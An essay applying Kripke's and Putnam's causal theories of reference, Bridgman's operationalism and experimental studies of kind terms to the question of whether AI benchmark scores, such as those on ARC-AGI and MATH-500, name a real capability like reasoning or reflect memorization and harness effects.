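# Causal theories of reference and whether a test can name a real quantity

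## What it would mean for a test score to be about something

Causal theories of reference, from the philosophy of language, try to explain how a word comes to stand for something in the world. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave the best-known versions in the 1970s. On their view, people can use samples or a rough test to attach a word to a substance or property before they know what it is, and later inquiry can show that the test was a poor one. Philosophers developed the theory mainly for proper names and words like "water". It is much less clear whether it also covers the words that AI developers attach to test scores, such as "reasoning".

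The history of one benchmark shows why this matters. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, so he gave each task its own rule, which was meant to stop test-takers from preparing.

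People and programs found ways around this. In the first competition, in 2020, the best single entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but a later count found that 49% of them had been solved by at least one team. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, attribute most of that to brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of candidate rules until one fits the examples. The organisers had also reused 100 hidden tasks in every competition up to 2024 and given out about 10,000 scores on them, so entrants could tune their programs to those tasks without seeing them. The second version, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the tasks harder. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning competition score on it was 24% that year and 91.25% in December 2026.

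By then the makers had a different worry about both versions. A developer can have a model repeatedly invent tasks of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. After a few million of these, a hidden task is no longer very new to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence comes from a run of Google's Gemini 3. The model received the grids as arrays of digits, and the prompt did not mention ARC or colours, yet in its written reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the benchmark's own colour code. Its training data therefore very probably included ARC material. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, concede that they cannot measure how much this contributed to its correct answers, but they concluded that the design had to change.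 The third version replaces the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions.

Mathematics provides cleaner evidence of passing by memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. Wu and colleagues then built a replacement test, much as Chollet had, from randomly generated arithmetic that no model could have seen.

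The first version of such a test was right about which systems could solve its tasks, so if it was wrong, it was wrong about something else. The natural candidate is the test's target, which *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, treats as the same throughout, with each version repairing the one before. This only makes sense if the target is something beyond success on the tasks of any one version. That is a substantial assumption, and according to a well-known doctrine it is a mistake.

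### Bridgman's doctrine

In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman proposed defining each concept through the procedure for applying it. He had produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and because every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, he had to ask what his own numbers meant. He was also influenced by Einstein. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, until Einstein asked how anyone would tell. Bridgman wanted to rule out such surprises for good. With his kind of definition, he wrote, we "need run no danger of having to revise our attitude toward nature". He held that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). An operational definition of this kind makes a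 term mean nothing more than the result of a stated test or measuring procedure.

Applied to a benchmark, the doctrine works out as follows.

1. Let "reasons" mean "scores at least 85% on ARC-AGI-1", and nothing more.
2. Then to ask whether a system that scored 90% really reasons is to ask whether a system that scored at least 85% scored at least 85%. The answer is yes, whether it got there by memory, by search or in some other way.
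3. So the test cannot be wrong about reasoning. Somebody may add up the score incorrectly or load the wrong tasks, but then they have failed to carry out the test.
4. Now change the tasks. This is a new procedure, so the word defined by it expresses a new concept. A system that passes the old test and fails the new one has one property and lacks another, and neither result corrects the other.

The third step, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Donald Gillies, is that if a measuring method defines its concept, the method is automatically valid and there is nothing to investigate. The fourth is Bridgman's own. One surveyor lays a rod end to end along a field, and another sights the far corner through a theodolite and calculates the length. Bridgman held that, strictly speaking, they are measuring two different things and should use two names. The two lengths agree wherever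 anyone has been able to compare them, but he accepted this only as a practical reason for keeping the single word.

This has odd consequences for current benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version of ARC-AGI with the standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With a different harness, it scored 99.9% (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*). On the strict doctrine, the two scores are results for two different concepts rather than better and worse estimates of one ability, so it makes no sense to ask which is right.

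OpenAI clearly thought there was a further question. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it said it was puzzled that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly at puzzle games after solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. The company changed the harness so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history, and the scores tripled. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol now finished all six levels. A follower of Bridgman can be surprised that two results fail to go together, but cannot say that the official harness had missed something.

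The logician L. J. Russell made the general objection in 1928. The encyclopedia entry *Operationalism* (Schlesinger, 1967) reports his argument that scientists regularly call one operation better than another, and can only do so relative to something that exists apart from both. Bridgman's own description of measuring with a rod seems to support this. He noted that the rod must be at a standard temperature, or the physicist must correct for the difference, and that it must not be a magnet. This raises the question of what these corrections bring the reading closer to.

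An operationalist can reply that the corrections are part of the procedure. This works for the corrections physicists already know about. But suppose somebody discovers another disturbance next year and corrects for it. Physicists will say that their earlier measurements of length were slightly wrong. The operationalist has to say that physicists have stopped talking about length in the old sense and started talking about something else, which is a strange description of what looks like an ordinary improvement.

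The memory test that Wu and colleagues used is a good example, because Anand (2026) has since audited it in *How Much Is Left Matters*. Anand ran the test on seven models with problems from a mathematics contest held in February 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen them. Given the first 80% of a problem, the models still produced the exact remainder 6.2% of the time, often because all that remained was a stock ending such as a request to find m+n. Given 60% or less, they never did, so the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B stands. The test probably errs in the other direction too. Two models that their developer had built from Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no recall of this kind, though Anand treats this only as consistent with a miss. Anand calls the first kind of error a false positive and the second a false negative, terms that would be meaningless if remembering a problem were the same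 thing as completing it from a fragment.

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected to the fourth step in particular. He argued that if every procedure defines its own concept, concepts of length will multiply endlessly, and scientists will lose the simple, unified account of nature they seek. The problem would be worse for benchmarks than for length, since people change the wording of a prompt far more often than surveyors change instruments.

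In 1938 Bridgman conceded that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". The psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose field took up operational definitions more eagerly than physics did, wrote in *The Operational Analysis of Psychological Terms* that the claim of synonymy "cannot be taken literally". But Bridgman's demand for evidence that two procedures measure the same thing survives these objections fairly well. He did not deny that they might, but he thought somebody had to show it, and that a shared name or a run of agreeing numbers was not enough. By that standard, the shared name "ARC-AGI" does not establish that the three sets of tasks that carry it measure the same thing.

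### The alternative

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing, kind or quantity it stands for, as between "Everest" and a particular mountain. A term's extension is everything the term is true of, so the extension of "moon of Mars" is Phobos and Deimos. A natural kind is a class whose members share properties because of something that explains them, which lets us predict what a new member will be like. Gold is the standard example, since the make-up of its atoms explains why different pieces melt at the same temperature. The things on somebody's desk also form a class, but knowing nine of them does little to help us predict the tenth. A quantity is a property, such as mass, whose degrees can be ordered and, in good cases, numbered on a scale.

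A construct is the attribute that the makers of a psychological test or a benchmark intend it to measure. For a school test made up of passages and questions, it might be reading comprehension. A capability term is a word for something a person or an AI model can do, such as "translation" or "reasoning". Test-makers can intend to measure an attribute that does not exist, and a capability term may likewise refer to nothing real.

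The alternative to Bridgman's view is that a test picks out something it detects imperfectly. People use the tasks, and the performers who do well on them, to settle what "reasoning" refers to, which is roughly whatever in those performers mostly explains their success. The word then doesn't mean passing the test, since a system can pass without having the property because it remembers the answers, or have the property and fail because the harness discards its notes. In such cases, the first version of the benchmark was wrong about which systems had the property, or how much of it they had, and a later version can be a better test of the same property. Putnam answered operationalism along these lines, and the standard supporting example is that physicists changed thermometers while still talking about temperature. The philosopher Uljana Feest, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,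 reads many psychologists as having always meant their operational definitions this way, as provisional statements of what indicates the thing they were talking about. But this view carries a risk that Bridgman's avoids, because it requires the tasks to have picked out something, and preferably one thing. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from memorization, the near-exact retrieval of text seen before, and from comprehension, and holds that many reasoning benchmarks have solutions of all three kinds. If what remains after setting aside memorization and comprehension is again a mixture, "reasoning" may have no single property to name.

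### Whose word is it?

This question is easy to confuse with the question of what a language model's words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that those words refer to nothing. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that a language model has no intentions of the right kind, because it is trained only to predict which piece of text is likely to come next.

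The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen take the opposite side, relying on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on the world outside the speaker's head. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, who did prove it, because she got the name from people who use it for Peano. Perhaps a model trained on those people's writing gets the name in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Kripke's condition that whoever picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. For example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to his aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

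Both disputes draw on the same theory of reference, but they are about different speakers. When we ask whether a benchmark score is about anything, we are asking only about the word "reasoning" as the researcher uses it to describe the model. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that prints "I reasoned step by step" has said nothing, but the researcher's word could still name a property of the model, just as "digestion" names a process in animals that have no word for it. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, "reasoning" in the model's output refers to whatever it refers to when we use it, and we would still have to find out what that is.

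## Thought experiments: a test as a way of pointing

Putnam's essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) contains the best-known argument that people can name something before they know what it is. Floyd (2010), in *Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'"*, reads it partly as an answer to the idea, popular in the 1960s, that changing your beliefs about a thing changes what you mean by the word for it. On that idea, a chemist who adopts a new theory of acids starts talking about something else, much as Bridgman thought a surveyor does by changing instruments. Putnam wanted to be able to say that the chemist had learned something about acids.

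Putnam argued against a pair of assumptions that he found in nearly every earlier theory of meaning. One is that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain state of mind, which a person could be in whatever the outside world was like. The other is that a word's meaning settles its extension. If both are true, the words of two people whose minds are exactly alike must be true of the same things. Putnam tried to describe two people for whom this fails.

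### Twin Earth

Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. Some of its people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and taps tastes like water and quenches thirst, and nobody can tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures. But instead of H2O, it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. If a spaceship from Earth landed there, the crew would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets. After some chemistry, they would report home that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

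The story so far is consistent with the two assumptions, because the chemists on the two planets have different beliefs about what they drink. So Putnam moves it back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemical composition of the liquid they called "water". Oscar, on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth who matches him in every thought and feeling. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" was nevertheless true of H2O and only H2O, as it was in 1950, and that his double's word was true of XYZ. If somebody had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have called it water and been wrong. Since their minds match, the difference in what their words refer to must come from outside them, and the only relevant difference there is the liquid.

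Putnam describes how people explain words like "water" to each other, in reply to the sceptic who says that in 1750 the word applied to any clear, drinkable liquid of the sort found in lakes, XYZ included, and that chemists later narrowed it. Someone points at a glass and says "this is water", assuming that the liquid in it is the same liquid as most of the stuff she and her neighbours have called water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, she takes her explanation back. If she is right, then to be water is to be the same liquid as what is in the glass. Being the same liquid is an example of a same-kind relation, the relation that a new case must bear to the original samples to fall under the word.

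Nobody can tell by looking whether two samples stand in this relation. Putnam calls it a theoretical relation, meaning that it may take any amount of science to find out whether it holds, and that later science may overturn the answer. In 1750, an English speaker would have believed that XYZ was the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan. By 1850, a chemist could have known that it was not. On Putnam's account, the two were asking about the same relation and disagreed about whether it held.

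The word "most" also matters, because it allows for errors in the original sample. Kripke (1980) makes the same allowance for gold in *Naming and Necessity*. He imagines people introducing "gold" as the name of the substance found in almost all of the items in some collection. A few of the items may be fool's gold, which people will throw out once they learn to recognise it. If the collection is much more mixed, Kripke thinks people may say that there are two kinds of gold, or they may stop using the word. Putnam adds that if the local samples of "water" had had no underlying structure in common, anything that looked and tasted like water would have been water. Something like this has happened with jade and with the names of some diseases. So people can point at samples without picking out a single kind, and this may go unnoticed for centuries.

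### Two readings of "this is water"

Putnam distinguishes two things that a person might mean by the explanation. Let W stand for any possible world, that is, any way things could have been, and let sample(W) be the liquid she points to in W. The two readings are:

(1) For every W and every x in W: x is water ↔ x is the same liquid as sample(W).

(2) For every W and every x in W: x is water ↔ x is the same liquid as sample(the actual world).

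On reading (1), the sample changes from world to world, so if XYZ had filled the glass and the lakes, XYZ would have been water. On reading (2), the sample is always the liquid actually in the glass, and we compare every other liquid with it, including those in imagined situations. On this reading, if XYZ filled the lakes, people would drink something other than water and call it "water". Putnam thinks we intend reading (2).

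Kripke calls a word that works like this a rigid designator. It stands for the same thing in every possible situation in which it stands for anything. "Nixon" is rigid, and "the President of the United States in 1970" is not, because Humphrey might have won the election but could not have been Nixon. Kripke also distinguishes giving a word's meaning from fixing its reference, which is using a sample, test or description to pick out what the word stands for. Suppose someone introduces "one metre" as the length of a certain stick at a certain moment. He can still say that the stick would have been longer than a metre if somebody had heated it at that moment. That would be a contradiction if "one metre" meant "the length of this stick, whatever it is".

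A test can take the place of the pointing finger. Suppose people explain "water" as whatever passes certain checks of look, taste and boiling point. Putnam says that such an operational definition is "simply a way of pointing out a standard". The standard is the local stuff that normally passes, and to be water is to be the same liquid as that. XYZ on a distant planet can therefore pass the checks without being water. So can a sample in the next room, if its make-up differs from that of most of what passes around here. The second case matters more to people who use tests, because it means that a test can help to settle what a word stands for and still misclassify some of the things it is used on.

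Errors in the other direction are possible too. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) points out that a lemon that never turns yellow is still a lemon, and a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. He contrasts these words with "one-criterion" words such as "bachelor", which apply to whatever meets a single criterion, and to nothing else. "Scored at least 85% on ARC-AGI-1" is a one-criterion phrase. Whether "reasons" could be a word like "lemon" depends on whether the systems that score well share something it could name.

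### Archimedes and the false gold

Twin Earth is far-fetched, but the essay's second case is much closer to an ordinary mistake. Suppose a piece of metal, X, passes every test for gold available in Archimedes' time, but a modern laboratory can easily tell it from gold. Archimedes looks it over and calls it *chrysos*, the Greek word we translate as "gold". Is he right?

A follower of Bridgman has to say that Archimedes was right to call X gold, since X passed the tests of his day. Putnam says that Archimedes was wrong, because in calling X gold he was claiming that it had the same hidden structure as any normal piece of gold from the neighbourhood, as well as the look and weight of gold, and X did not have that structure.

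Putnam's short justification for saying that Archimedes was wrong is that we are judging by the best theory we have. He expected this to satisfy only those who already agreed with him. A realist here is someone who thinks that Archimedes and modern chemists were describing the same stuff and that the chemists describe it better. To someone who doubts this, judging Archimedes' use of a word by our theory is as arbitrary as judging it by a Neanderthal's.

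His longer answer depends much less on our authority. Since X has a different structure from gold, it would behave differently in some experiments. It might separate into two metals when melted, or vaporise at a different temperature. If Archimedes watched us do these experiments, he would need no atomic theory to see that X does not behave like the other things he calls gold, and Putnam thinks he would eventually conclude that it might not be gold. If we then told him that gold has a certain structure, that X lacks it, and that this explains what he had just seen, Putnam has no doubt that Archimedes would agree.

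I find it hard to improve on this as a description of how people discover that a test is faulty.

It starts with an item that passes the test but behaves unlike most of the others, and it needs no finished theory of what the test was measuring. Researchers caught Qwen2.5-Math-7B answering from memory in a similar way. Still, as Putnam admits, the experiments do not prove that X isn't gold, since things of one kind often behave differently from each other. To conclude that X isn't gold, Archimedes would also have to think that this sort of difference matters, which depends on his own views.

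### Heat

Kripke's discussion of heat comes closer to measurement, because an effect fixes the reference and there is no sample to point to. He imagines people introducing "heat" as the name for whatever external phenomenon gives them a certain sensation. Physicists later found that this phenomenon is the motion of molecules.

Kripke imagines two situations to show that "heat" names the phenomenon we pick out by a certain sensation, not whatever gives people that sensation. In the first, people lack the nerve endings needed to feel heat. Heat would still exist and fires would still heat kettles, but nobody would feel it. In the second, people's nerves are wired so that light gives them the sensation we get from a hot stove. Kripke thinks we should say that light would feel the way heat actually feels, and that it would be a mistake to say that light would be heat.

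Kripke deliberately leaves temperature aside because it also raises the question of how to set the scale. He says only that one body is hotter than another if and only if its molecules have a higher average kinetic energy. A sensation has many causes, and "whatever causes it" does not specify which one we mean. His example does not address this problem, which becomes serious for instruments.

Gray (2006), in *Natural phenomenon terms*, objects that one of Kripke's own examples counts against his account. Kripke treats "light" the way he treats "heat". It names whatever affects our eyes in a certain way, which turned out to be a stream of photons. But radio waves and X-rays are also streams of photons that differ from visible light only in wavelength, and nothing in the spectrum marks off the part we can see. If "light" named the underlying phenomenon, radio waves ought to be light. Scientists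 normally use the word only for the visible band, so what counts as light still depends on our eyes.

This is a good objection, and it concerns a word that people really use rather than an imagined planet. It shows that scientists can discover exactly what a test responds to and still keep the word for the part that the test detects. Gray accepts that "heat" is different in one respect, since things can be far hotter than anyone could feel, but he complains that Kripke has only imaginary cases in which something else produces the sensation, whereas fool's gold actually exists. He seems to have overlooked chilli, which produces a burning feeling by acting on some of the same nerve endings as heat. Nobody who rubs chilli cream on a sore knee concludes that the cream is at a high temperature.

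### Experts and chains

Most people who use a word were not there when it was first attached to something, and Kripke gives a separate account of how they acquire it. After an initial "baptism", speakers pass the word from one to another, each intending to keep its reference. That is how Lucy could talk about Peano even though her only belief about him was false.

Reference depends on the actual chain through which the speaker got the name, even if the speaker misremembers it. Kripke imagines a man who heard "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator but later comes to believe he heard it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The man still refers to the orator. A chain is not always enough, however. "Santa Claus" goes back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. Kripke said he was offering a better picture of reference than the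 one he was attacking, not a set of exact conditions.

Putnam was interested in how speakers depend on each other at a single time. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one was the same as his concept of the other. His word "elm" was still true of elms and not of beeches, because other people could tell them apart and he used the words as they did. He called this the division of linguistic labour. For example, some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few know how to check whether a ring is really gold. The wearers and sellers can use the word "gold" well by relying on those few.

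In 1750 there were no such experts on water, since no chemist on either planet could have told H2O from XYZ. Oscar's word got its extension from the liquid around him. A newspaper reader who wonders whether an AI model reasons can defer to researchers, as a ring-wearer defers to an assayer. The researchers are more like Oscar. If the test is the best evidence they have, they have nobody to defer to, and their word can name a hidden property only if the systems they are testing have one.

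### Where Kripke and Putnam part

Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, argues that Kripke and Putnam held different theories, though philosophers often speak of a single "Kripke–Putnam theory". Both agreed that descriptions do not give the meaning of a word like "gold", and Putnam took the idea of chains from Kripke, though he preferred to stress that the use of names is collective. Hacking suggests that one word for each is enough to distinguish them, "essence" for Kripke and "interest" for Putnam.

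Kripke came to the subject from questions about what could have been otherwise. In his view, once scientists found that gold is the element with atomic number 79, they had found its essence. Nothing without that number could have been gold, although it took experiments to find this out. Putnam said much the same about water in 1975 but later took it back. In 1983 he pointed out that we might imagine a world where water existed only as H6O3 molecules. Hacking thinks this only requires a more careful formula, since the hydrogen and oxygen are still in a ratio of two to one. In a second retraction in 1990, Putnam went further, holding that asking what it takes to be water in all possible worlds "makes no sense at all" and that there is no necessity of this kind beyond what the laws of physics require.

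Under Putnam's same-kind relation, two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their *important* physical properties, and he said from the start that importance depends on people's interests. Composition is usually what matters, but not always. Hacking's example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. The exact proportions are not critical, and a strict believer in essences would deny that it is a natural kind. Alchemists cared about dissolving gold, and by that standard two batches that dissolved it were the same liquid.

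This difference affects what it means for a test to be wrong. If Kripke is right, once people have a good enough sample, nature determines which new cases belong with it. If Putnam is right, people's purposes also help determine this, so two laboratories with the same samples but different purposes could disagree about a new case without either being mistaken. To say that the old test was wrong, they would first have to say which similarity mattered to them.

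### What the argument takes for granted

The whole argument depends on speakers intending reading (2) and meaning something below the surface by "the same liquid". Putnam thought there could be no serious doubt about this for speakers of modern English, though he did not survey them, as others have since done. He was more careful about ancient Greek, and there is a little evidence against him there. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, cites the historian G. E. R. Lloyd on experiments that Aristotle described. Aristotle applied his word for water to the liquid that collects on a lid over heated wine, which would have contained some alcohol. Lloyd thinks that if we call this an error, we are reading a modern idea of pure substances into Aristotle. A follower of Putnam can answer that Aristotle made the same sort of mistake as Archimedes did about X. To decide between them, we would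 need to know how Aristotle would have reacted if shown that this liquid and ordinary water behave differently.

Intending to name a kind may not be enough to name one in any case. Wikforss, in *Naming natural kinds*, argues against the view that we can tell from a word's meaning alone whether it is a natural-kind term. If that is right, the most a speaker can intend is to name a kind if there is one, and she may be wrong about whether she has succeeded.

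Other critics object to Twin Earth itself. McDowell argues that Putnam was no longer entitled to his verdict once he gave up essences. Chemists care about the structure of water because it explains how water behaves. If they found a liquid that behaved exactly like water but had a quite different structure, they would have to conclude that something was badly wrong with chemistry, including their reasons for thinking that structure was what mattered. McDowell suspects that there would then be no fact about whether the new liquid was water. J. T. M. Miller argues in *‘Water’ and ‘Water’* that the thought experiment requires Oscar and his double to use the same word, and that Putnam cannot explain why they do.

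McDowell's objection is strong against a perfect duplicate of water. Putnam asked for less, since XYZ only had to pass for water under normal conditions, but it is hard to say how much less would be enough. Neither objection much weakens the false gold case, which has one speaker and one word. X also behaves differently from gold when melted, which gives Archimedes a reason to care about structure. We can show without Twin Earth that a test can help fix what a word refers to and still be wrong about some cases. We need Twin Earth only for Putnam's bolder claim that two identical minds can mean different things.

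A more general worry is that "the same substance" may not be a single relation. McDowell points out that ice and liquid water count as different in the theory of fluid flow but as the same stuff in elementary chemistry. Häggqvist and Wikforss (2018), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, argue that the account depends on micro-essentialism, the view that a hidden structure makes each thing a member of its kind, and that this view is untenable. Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, replies that the theory's prospects are better than they suppose. Gold is about the most favourable example available, because atomic number sorts the elements so cleanly. The critics have given good reasons not to assume that other words pick out kinds as clearly.

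### What an antirealist may still say

Putnam admitted that his argument would not persuade a thoroughgoing antirealist, someone who thinks that truth makes sense only within a theory. Such a person can say that Archimedes was justified in calling X gold, that we would not be, and that there is no further fact about whether what he said was true. Putnam thought this position was at least consistent. He objected to people who hold it but keep the notion of an extension by defining it through whatever tests are in use. Extension depends on truth, so anyone who gives up truth across theories should give up extensions across theories too.

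Putnam argued for realism on the grounds that scientists talk as though later theories describe the same things better than earlier ones did, and that it is hard to explain how they communicate results if this is wrong. In another paper, Putnam (1975) noted that the realist's argument depends on the success of science, and that positivists have replies to the argument, including their own theories of explanation.

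A year later he changed his mind about part of this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* dates the shift to 1976. *Realism and Reason*, which Putnam published soon afterwards, describes the view he had turned against, on which even a theory that was ideal by every human standard might be false. His new argument came from mathematical logic. In a simple version, we pair each object in the world with some object, so that every object is used as a partner exactly once. If "gold" now stands for the partners of the gold things, "in Syracuse" stands for the partners of the things in Syracuse, and every other word is reinterpreted in the same way, then every sentence that was true before is still true. So the truth of our theories, taken together, cannot settle what our words refer to. If somebody says that "gold" refers to the stuff that causes us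 to use it, Putnam replies that "causes" is one more word to reinterpret. Realists answer that the causal connection itself fixes what the word refers to, whatever we say about it.

Putnam remained an externalist when he made this argument. He thought we could still talk about reference from inside our own theory, and say from there that Archimedes was wrong. An antirealist who won't say even that still has to accept the result of the melting experiment. She can agree that the new tests are more useful, because they sort metals into groups that behave alike. She denies only that the old tests had been about one of those groups all along.

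## Experiments on how people use kind words

Putnam expected English speakers to agree that a liquid that looks like water but has a different composition is not water. Since the 1990s, psychologists and philosophers have tested cases like this on more than two thousand people, but the researchers disagree about how to interpret the answers. Some agree with Putnam that hidden structure determines what a word like "water" applies to. Others think people go by how a thing looks and what they use it for. A growing number hold that such words have two senses, one tied to structure and one to appearance, so the same liquid can be water in one sense but not in the other. The disagreement matters for tests because a test that checks only outward signs can misidentify a sample only if the word's application depends on something else as well.

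### Tea and salt water

In *Water Is Not H2O*, Malt (1994) asked people to estimate the percentage of H2O in various liquids, some called water and some not. If hidden structure determines what we call water, people should give higher estimates for the liquids called water. They did on average, but the estimates for the two groups overlapped considerably. People estimated that tea is 91% H2O and salt water 83%, although salt water is presumably water and tea is not. In other tasks, people's ratings of how typical a liquid was as an example of water were more closely related to its importance in human life than to its estimated H2O content. The four experiments involved 159 undergraduates.

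The linguist Barbara Abbott replied that tea *is* water with something added, and that we call it "tea" because that word is more informative, just as we might call a dog a spaniel. This is reasonable, since what people call a thing is only a rough guide to what they think it is. Malt's estimation task also left out the case Putnam cared about, a liquid that looks like water but contains no H2O. Her participants thought that tea and salt water were both mostly H2O.

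Undergraduates may also be the wrong people to ask. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated several of Malt's tasks in Italy with chemists and laypeople, using about 23 people for each list of liquids. The laypeople's estimates averaged 69% H2O for the waters and 51% for the other liquids, which mainly suggests that they had little idea what any of them contained. The chemists' averages were 96% and 68%, but the gap between the two lists was not reliably larger for chemists. The chemists' ratings of how typical each kind of water was also mostly followed its importance in human life. Adding the H2O estimates to the prediction of these ratings raised the share of variation explained only from 65% to 67%. Composition did matter to the chemists when they judged which sentences about water were acceptable. So chemists seem to give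 composition a bit more weight than other people do, but otherwise use the everyday word in much the same way.

### Robot cats

Braisby, Franks and Hampton (1996), in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts*, used cases closer to the philosophers' own. They took Putnam's story in which cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars, and wrote similar stories for water, tigers, gold, bronze, lemons and oaks. In one version, scientists discover that all cats, including your pet Tibby, are robots. Putnam predicts that people will still call them cats and say they had been wrong about what cats are. In another version, cats are mammals, but the vet finds that Tibby is a robot. Here the prediction is that people will say Tibby was never a cat.

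London undergraduates, 28 in the first experiment and 37 in the second, marked statements about each story as true or false. The statements came in pairs, such as "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars". The table gives the share of pairs in which a student answered both statements as Kripke and Putnam would predict. A student who guessed would do this for about 25% of the pairs.

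| Discovery and type of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The whole kind is different: "Cats do exist" | 88% | 87% |
| The whole kind is different: "Tibby is a cat" | 58% | 76% |
| One individual is different: "Tibby is a cat" | 46% | 47% |

In the last row, the students still accepted the odd one out as a member of the kind about half the time. This result is the most troubling for Putnam, because a single robot among ordinary cats is like the piece of false gold that passed Archimedes' tests.

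The students also contradicted themselves. In the first experiment, they marked both statements true or both false in about a third of their answers about whether Tibby is a cat. Braisby and colleagues conclude that "cat" has more than one sense and that the students moved between them. Some of the contradictions may instead come from confusion. Each statement has two halves, and a student who is sure that Tibby is a robot may mark the whole statement true because of its second half. In the second experiment, which gave students two practice items and shuffled the stories, the rate fell to between 15% and 20%. That is still high, but the drop suggests that confusion accounted for part of the original figure.

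### One person, two answers

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon defend the two-sense view in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016). They argue that a kind word stands for whatever lies at the start of its causal history in some conversations, and for whatever fits the description people associate with it in others.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, let people answer that something both is and is not a member of a kind. They recruited 600 people online and kept the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some read about a Twin Earth substance or animal that looked just like ours but differed underneath, then chose between three statements: that it is water (or gold, or a tiger), that it is not, or that there is a sense in which it is, but "ultimately" a sense in which it is "not truly water at all".

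| | Two senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Only a quarter of people gave Putnam's answer, that the liquid is simply not water. But the wording of the two-sense statement also favours structure, since it says that the liquid is not water when you think about what being water really means. Counting everyone who chose either answer, 79% put structure first in some way. Some people also seem to have found the long two-sense statement attractive whatever the facts were, since 15% still chose it when the liquid neither looked like water nor shared its chemistry.

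In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the long statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For the lookalikes, the average was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it is not truly". Both are slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer this way about any borderline case. They suggest asking whether a man of 5'11" is in one sense really tall and in another really not tall. If people say yes to that too, their answers about water are weaker evidence for two senses.

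Their experiments on context are more persuasive. People were less willing to count the lookalikes as members of the kind when the question arose from a university's rule about science exams than from a town's rule about, say, home pools. Similarly, people more readily called genetically modified salmon "salmon" at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. That result held for 150 people recruited online and for 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness is unlikely to explain it.

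Earlier studies had given mixed results. Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja (2009) reported evidence that ordinary speakers use kind words as externalists say they do, while Genone and Lombrozo (2012) used their results to support hybrid theories, on which causal history and description both help to determine reference. Tobia and colleagues cite both papers as signs that hidden structure is not people's only criterion. Haukioja and Jylkkä later moved towards that view. In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2021), they and Nyquist found in three experiments that both appearance and underlying nature were central to people's judgements. They also found that the judgements came in degrees, and that a new sample counted as a member of the kind to the extent that it resembled the standard ones. This fits badly with the idea that kind words have two separate senses, each of which ought to give a definite yes or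 no.

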